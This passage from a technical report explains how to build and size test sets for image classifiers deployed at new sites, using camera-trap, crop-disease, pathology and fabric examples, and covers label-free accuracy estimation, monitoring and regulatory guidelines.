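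The people who pick images within a site should follow a fixed rule, such as a random draw from each week, and shouldn't see the model's output. Looking for images that the model gets wrong will make the score too low, and dropping images that the system rejects will make it too high, as it would have in the Thai eye clinics. One frame from each burst is enough, since the others add little information.

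Random sampling works badly for rare conditions. If 2% of leaves are diseased, 400 random photographs will include about eight diseased leaves. A sensitivity of 80% measured on eight leaves has a margin of error of roughly 28 points. Evaluators therefore need extra positives from another source, such as laboratory records. They should report sensitivity and specificity separately and use the true prevalence to calculate how many alarms will be false.

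### Write the label rules and measure agreement

Before labelling starts, the team should write down what each class includes and how to label doubtful cases, such as an otherwise healthy leaf with one brown spot or a photograph with two animals. The rules should depend on what users will do with the model's answer. They should also match the training labels where possible, so that a difference in naming doesn't count as an error.

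At least two people should label the same sample without seeing each other's answers or the model's. The share of images on which they agree is easy to understand but can be high by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators each call 80% of leaves healthy and agree on 90% of the leaves. If they had labelled at random in those proportions, they would be expected to agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.69, which could be considerably higher. The team should calculate agreement before the annotators discuss their disagreements, because discussion raises agreement. Low agreement usually means that the labelling rules need rewriting, or that a photograph isn't enough to decide and the label has to come from a laboratory test.

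Having a program draft the labels saves time, but people tend to leave the drafts as they are. For the MammalWeb set, a detector drew 20,988 boxes around animals. Reviewers checked every image, removed 774 boxes, added 180 and adjusted 225, but left 95% of the detector's boxes unchanged. The same detector is part of SpeciesNet, one of the systems that Fergus compared, so the labels may favour SpeciesNet slightly. Reviewers also missed some animals. Fergus looked at 48 randomly chosen cases in which the new classifier had reported an animal in a photograph labelled empty, and at least five did show an animal.

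### Freeze the set and keep it out of training

Once the labels are final, the team should freeze the set by saving a hash of every file along with its label and the version of the rules. They should also decide on the main score, the cut-off and how to treat rejected images, and do both before anyone runs a model on the set. The images should be stored where training programs can't access them.

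They also need to check that the images aren't already in the training data. Fergus had good reason to think that the MammalWeb photographs were new, because they were collected separately from the training archive. But a comparison of hashes found 1,039 of the 21,640 test images (4.8%) in the archive, 954 of them in its training part. They came from 25 of the 51 known contributors. Fergus removed every burst that contained one, which left 20,212 images. This check finds only identical files, so a search for near-duplicates, like the one for waste photographs, would be safer.

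Other photographs by the same contributors could still come from cameras that supplied training images, so Fergus also scored the models on 1,850 images from the 26 contributors with no known overlap. The adapted classifier was right on 90.5% of these and 88.8% of the main set, so there is no sign that shared cameras inflated its score.

### How many images, and from how many sites

If the images are independent, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 times the standard deviation of the score. With 400 images and 80% accuracy, the standard deviation is 2 points and the margin is ±3.9 points.

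Images from one site aren't independent, like those from one home in Dollar Street. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) adjusts for this with the design effect, which the statistician Leslie Kish introduced for surveys in 1965:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of images per site. The within-site correlation ρ is the share of the total variance in correctness that lies between sites. Dividing the total number of images by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent images that would be equally informative.

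If the 400 images come from 20 sites and ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The images are then equivalent to 400/2.9 = 138 independent ones, and the margin grows to ±6.7 points. At 80% accuracy, even a correlation of 0.1 means that the true accuracy varies between sites with a standard deviation of 13 points. Correlations can be stronger when each person contributes several images or other recordings. In an example from *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), 600 segments of brain recordings, 20 per person with a correlation of 0.6, are equivalent to only 48 independent ones.

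The table shows how the margin changes with the number of sites, for an accuracy of 80% and ρ = 0.1.

| Sites | Images per site | Total images | Effective sample size | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 138 | ±6.7 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 183 | ±5.8 |
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 211 | ±5.4 |
| 100 | 4 | 400 | 308 | ±4.5 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 400 | ±3.9 |

Doubling the number of sites helps more than taking five times as many photographs at the same sites. If results from the same site have a correlation of 0.1, even an unlimited number of photographs from 20 sites would give no more precision than 20/0.1 = 200 independent photographs. A team that can take only 20 photographs per site needs about 56 sites for a margin of ±4 points.

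The formula assumes sites of similar size. If one of the 20 sites supplies 210 of the 400 images and the others supply ten each, the average is still 20 per site, but the effective sample size is only about 32. The exact calculation replaces m with the sum of the squared site sizes divided by the total number of images. In this example, that is 115. Capping the number of images per site avoids the problem.

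ρ isn't known in advance, so a small pilot helps to estimate it. After the test, evaluators can replace the formula with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole sites at random, with replacement, and recalculates the score. The choice of what to draw can change the conclusion. When group names such as "squirrel" counted as correct, the newest version of DeepFaune scored 2.6 points higher than Fergus's adaptation. Resampling bursts gave a 95% interval of 1.8 to 3.3 points for this difference, while resampling contributors, who roughly correspond to sites, gave −0.2 to 4.6 points. The second interval includes zero, so the newest version might not score higher at other sites. On the 1,850 images without known overlap, the contributor-based interval for the adapted classifier runs from 86.8% to 93.2%, about as wide as for 320 independent images.

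Each subgroup that gets its own score needs enough images too. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many labelled cases it takes to prove that a system is right at least 90% of the time when it gives an answer. If the true error rate is 5%, a single group needs 179 answered cases for an 80% chance of proving this. With 50 groups and the same overall risk of a false guarantee, each group needs 450. If the true error rate is 9%, just under the 10% limit, each of the 50 groups needs 13,407. A team with a modest budget can therefore prove that a system meets the requirement in a few groups if its error rate is well below the limit, but is very unlikely to manage this for many groups if the rate is close to the limit.

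### What to report beside the headline score

The next table gives invented results for the potato app, tested on 200 diseased and 200 healthy leaves from 20 farms.

| Result | Value |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on the new farms | 80% (95% interval 73% to 87%) |
| Accuracy on held-out images from the training collection | 94% |
| Gap | 14 points |
| Accuracy of a model trained on other photographs from the new farms | 88% |
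| Accuracy of two plant pathologists on the same photographs | 91% |
| Range across farms, 20 photographs each | 50% to 100% |
| Diseased leaves missed or rejected at the working cut-off | 25% |
| Healthy leaves flagged or rejected at the working cut-off | 15% |
| Photographs rejected, counted as errors | 24 of 400 |

The model trained on the new farms scores 6 points below the held-out score, and this drop measures difficulty. The app scores another 8 points lower because of transfer loss, which a developer might recover by collecting training images from similar farms. The pathologists' score gives some idea of how much can be learned from a photograph.

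Training a reference model takes many labelled images from the new setting, but even a few can be informative. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembled ten benchmarks in which the test data come from new places, people or times. In one, a model looks for breast cancer in small patches of microscope slides, with ten slides from each of five Dutch hospitals. A network trained on three hospitals correctly classified 93.2% of held-out patches from their slides, but only 71.0% of patches from nine slides from another hospital. Adding that hospital's tenth slide to the training set raised accuracy on the other nine to 82.9%. At least 12 of the 22 points lost therefore appear to be transfer loss. These figures are averages over ten training runs, with standard deviations of 5 to 10 points between runs.

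Results by site show whether an average hides a few places where the system fails, but scores based on few images vary widely by chance. If the true accuracy were 80% on every farm, scores from 20 photographs per farm would have a standard deviation of 9 points from sampling alone, and the lowest score among 20 farms would probably be in the low sixties. Scores for subgroups, such as patients grouped by age or skin colour, vary in the same way, so a report should give the number of images and sites behind each score.

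The errors a system makes at its working cut-off show what users will experience, which an AUC can't show. Evaluators should set that cut-off before the test, using images that aren't in the test set. If they suspect the model relies on a shortcut, they can add a background-only test, as was done for PlantVillage, with little extra work.

### The share of cases a system can accept

Many systems can answer when their confidence is high and pass the remaining cases to a person. For such a system, it is useful to report the share of cases it can answer while getting at least 95% of those answers right. To calculate this share, evaluators sort the test images by the model's confidence, highest first, and find the largest group at the top of the list in which at least 95% of the answers are correct.

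*From Benchmark to Deployment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this measure to a classifier that names the construction of a fabric, such as twill or jersey, from a photograph of a swatch. The team's collection, FabricFlow, has 10,316 photographs in 14 classes. About 29% of the test images in its existing split were exact copies of training images, which had raised accuracy from about 86% to 91%. The team removed this overlap and built a test set of 2,928 photographs whose content appeared only in archive batches. Many of these show rulers or are framed differently from the training images.

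| Method | Accuracy on archive swatches | Share accepted at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 58.0% | 1.6% |
| More variation in scale and framing during training | 64.0% | 7.4% |
| The same, plus averaging over three central crops of each photograph | 72.8% | 32.7% |

With standard training, the system could accept about 47 of the 2,928 swatches, so a person would still have to check nearly all of them. With both changes it could accept about 957. Accuracy rose by a quarter of its value, but the work that the system could take over grew twentyfold, largely because its confidence became a better guide to its errors. (The averages in the table differ by 14.8 points of accuracy, although the paper puts the gain at 13.5.)

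The test covers only seven of the 14 classes, so the difference between 58.0% and the 86% on the ordinary split isn't a proper measure of the gap. The accepted share can also be too high. If evaluators use the test labels to find the cut-off, the system will probably be slightly less than 95% accurate at that cut-off on new images. They should choose the cut-off on one group of sites and check it on another.

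The team also used penalties to choose a cut-off. They assigned 1 to a mistake within a fabric family, 5 to a confusion between knitted and woven fabrics, and 0.5 to a check by a person. On the ordinary test images, accepting every answer gave an average penalty of 0.342 per swatch, and sending the least certain 21% to a person reduced this to 0.188. The classifier makes more mistakes on archive swatches, so the best cut-off and the reduction would both be different there.

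### How a self-made test set can mislead

The most common weakness of a test set is small size, and a set with many images can still be too small if they come from few sites. The choice of sites can also make a set too hard. Koh and colleagues picked the test hospital for their cancer benchmark because its images looked the most distinctive, and they report selecting datasets with large performance drops for WILDS. They left out shifts that caused no appreciable drop, including one between locations in the driving collection BDD100K. The average drop in WILDS is therefore not a reliable estimate of the drop to expect at a typical new hospital or in a typical new city.

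A mismatch between a model's labels and the test set's can reverse a comparison. DeepFaune calls every squirrel "squirrel" and has only coarse groups for birds. When Fergus required the exact species, DeepFaune's newest version was right on 56.5% of the MammalWeb images and the British adaptation on 88.8%. When group names also counted as correct, DeepFaune scored 91.4% and the adaptation still 88.8%. The strict score matters to someone who needs to distinguish red squirrels from grey, but publishing it alone would have given the false impression that DeepFaune fails to recognise two in five animals.

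Finally, a test set starts to overstate accuracy if developers keep using it to make decisions, especially if its images come from few sites. If ten models with a true accuracy of 80% made unrelated errors, the best would score about 83% on 400 independent images, but about 85% on the 400 images from 20 sites. Fergus reports using the MammalWeb set to compare earlier systems and to choose a detector, which found 97% of the animals compared with 84% for the alternative. With so many images, that 13-point difference is unlikely to be luck. When the differences are smaller, it is better to divide the sites into a development part and a final part, and to record every use of the final part.

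### Leaving out whole sites

A team that can't collect new images can keep some of its existing sites out of training and test on them, losing only the training images from those sites. The WILDS camera-trap benchmark has 203,029 photographs from 323 cameras in several countries, with 182 labels, including "empty". Koh and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on photographs from 243 of the cameras. They tested it on photographs taken by the same cameras on other days and on photographs from two groups of new cameras.

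| Test images | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training cameras, validation days | 82.5% | 48.8 |
| Training cameras, test days | 75.7% | 47.0 |
| 32 new cameras, for validation | 62.7% | 37.4 |
| 48 new cameras, for testing | 71.6% | 31.0 |

Moving to new cameras lowered accuracy on the test images by 4 points and macro-F1 by 16. Macro-F1 gives a rare species as much weight as a common one, whereas accuracy depends heavily on the empty photographs, which make up about a third of the total. Conservationists often care most about the rare species.

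The drop in accuracy also differs between the two groups of new cameras, at 20 points on the validation images and 4 on the other group. Koh and colleagues attribute part of this difference to the number of empty photographs, which varies between cameras. An estimate from a single group of left-out sites can therefore be off by many points, even with thousands of images. It is better to leave out each group in turn and report the spread. Accuracy at the two new hospitals in the cancer benchmark differed by a similar amount, with 84.9% at one and 70.3% at the other, although the team had used the first hospital to decide when to stop training.

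Fergus cites a larger drop in a study of photographs from Canadian national parks, in which the best model's accuracy fell from 95.6% at the training locations to 68.7% at new ones.

Sites held out of training still use the same labelling rules as the rest of the collection, and often the same equipment, so the gap measured on them will often be smaller than the one a user in another organisation would see.

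### Estimating accuracy without labels

Labelling is usually the most expensive step, and several methods estimate accuracy without labels for the new images. Most use the model's confidence. The simplest takes the average confidence on the new images as the estimated accuracy, but neural networks tend to be overconfident. Average thresholded confidence corrects for this using labelled images from the old setting. If a model classifies 90% of those images correctly, the method sets a confidence threshold that 90% of them exceed. If only 70% of the new images exceed that threshold, the estimated accuracy is 70%.

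This method works only if a given level of confidence corresponds to the same accuracy in both settings. A model that identifies cows by the grass around them may be just as confident when it labels a camel on a lawn as a cow, so the method would not detect the error.

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such methods with 1,444 models on 29 datasets. It counted a method as effective on a dataset if the rank correlation between the method's estimates and the models' true accuracies was above 0.7.

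| Dataset | Kind of change | Effective methods (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial blur, noise and similar | 9 |
| ImageNet-C | Artificial blur, noise and similar | 4 |
| ImageNetV2 | New collection, same procedure | 5 |
| ObjectNet | Objects in unusual positions | 5 |
| WILDS camera traps | New cameras | 0 |
| TerraInc camera traps | New cameras | 0 |
| CheXpert chest X-rays, worst subgroup | Different patients | 1 |

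The team concludes that the methods mostly handle artificial distortions but not natural changes. This slightly overstates their success on artificial distortions, since fewer than half of the methods were effective on ImageNet-C. On the chest X-rays, six of the ten methods had a negative correlation, so they tended to rate worse models higher. Yu and colleagues think shortcuts are the cause. In a collection of celebrity portraits, for example, models misclassify blond men with high confidence because most blond people in the training images are women.

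A high rank correlation also doesn't show how far off an estimate is. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) measured that error in percentage points. Its tool, MOVAL, adjusts the confidence separately for each class and averages several estimates. The researchers trained a classifier for seven kinds of skin lesion on one collection and estimated its accuracy on seven collections from other institutions. Estimates from raw confidence were off by 20.8 points on average, and those from MOVAL by 3.9. The best variant of average thresholded confidence without the class-by-class adjustment was off by only 4.9.

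An average error of 3.9 points is about what one would get by labelling 70 independent images, if the true accuracy is near 80%. Avoiding that labelling helps when each label requires a biopsy, but for many other tasks 70 labels are easy to get. The errors also varied a lot between the seven collections, with a standard deviation of 3.8 points. MOVAL's estimates of other scores were much worse, with average errors of 16 points for sensitivity and 24 for precision across the skin lesions and two sets of artificially distorted images, so it can't replace a count of errors at the working cut-off.

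MOVAL is meant for changes of scanner, protocol or site. Its stated assumptions are that the labels mean the same thing in both settings and that the patients are similar, and it works best if prevalence is similar too. Someone who knows that a new setting meets these conditions has already ruled out several of the main causes of a gap.

### Monitoring after release

A test set measures a system's accuracy at one time, but accuracy can change as cameras break, suppliers change phones, and new plant diseases arrive. The most reliable check is to regularly label a small random sample of the images the system receives. Suppose a team labels 100 independent images each month for a system that is 80% accurate, and investigates whenever the score is below 72%. If nothing changes, the team has roughly a one in four chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If accuracy falls to 70%, it has about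 a two in three chance of noticing in any given month.

The sample has to include cases that the system answered confidently. When a system refers uncertain cases to people, they already label those cases, but these are only the hardest images. A test set built only from those labels would miss confident mistakes, which do the most harm because nobody checks them.

Teams can watch for some warning signs without labels by recording the share of rejected images, how often the system gives each answer, and any change of device or software. Label-free accuracy estimates can also provide warnings. Li and colleagues recommend a manual review or new labels if MOVAL's estimate falls below the acceptable level, if its confidence measures disagree, or if the estimated mix of classes moves away from that in the validation images. Such a warning is a reason to label some images, but its absence is weak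 evidence that the system is still accurate, given how these methods performed on new camera traps.

After a confirmed change, the team should add recent images to the test set, on a schedule that depends on how fast the setting changes. They should also keep scoring the old images, because otherwise they can't tell whether the model or the test has changed.

### Reporting guidelines and law

TRIPOD+AI, a checklist that Gary Collins and colleagues published in 2024, covers studies of models that predict a diagnosis or the course of a disease. Researchers using it should describe where and when they collected the data, justify the sample size, point out differences between the training and evaluation data, and report performance with confidence intervals, including for important subgroups. It is a guideline for writing papers, so a study can follow every item and still test the model only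 on images from a single hospital.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI systems that count as medical devices. Its draft guidance of January 2025 recommends that developers keep test data independent of training data, report results for subgroups and plan for monitoring after release. Under separate guidance from December 2024, the FDA can approve certain future changes, such as retraining, in advance if developers specify how they will test each new version. FDA guidance describes what the agency expects but isn't legally binding.

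The European Union's AI Act creates legal duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout a system's life, and the developer's instructions must state that level and the metric used. Article 10 requires test data to be sufficiently representative and to take account of the place and setting of the system's intended use. Neither article sets a minimum accuracy or explicitly requires a test at sites that supplied no training images. The high-risk list includes programs that recognise emotions from faces, but would not normally include a waste sorter or a camera trap.

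These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most systems on the list, but the European Parliament adopted an amending law in June. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the law's changes are mostly cosmetic and that it mainly bought time. The new date for systems on the list is December 2, 2027, as Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. For high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, the date is August 2028. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, the law is expected to take full effect in 2028.
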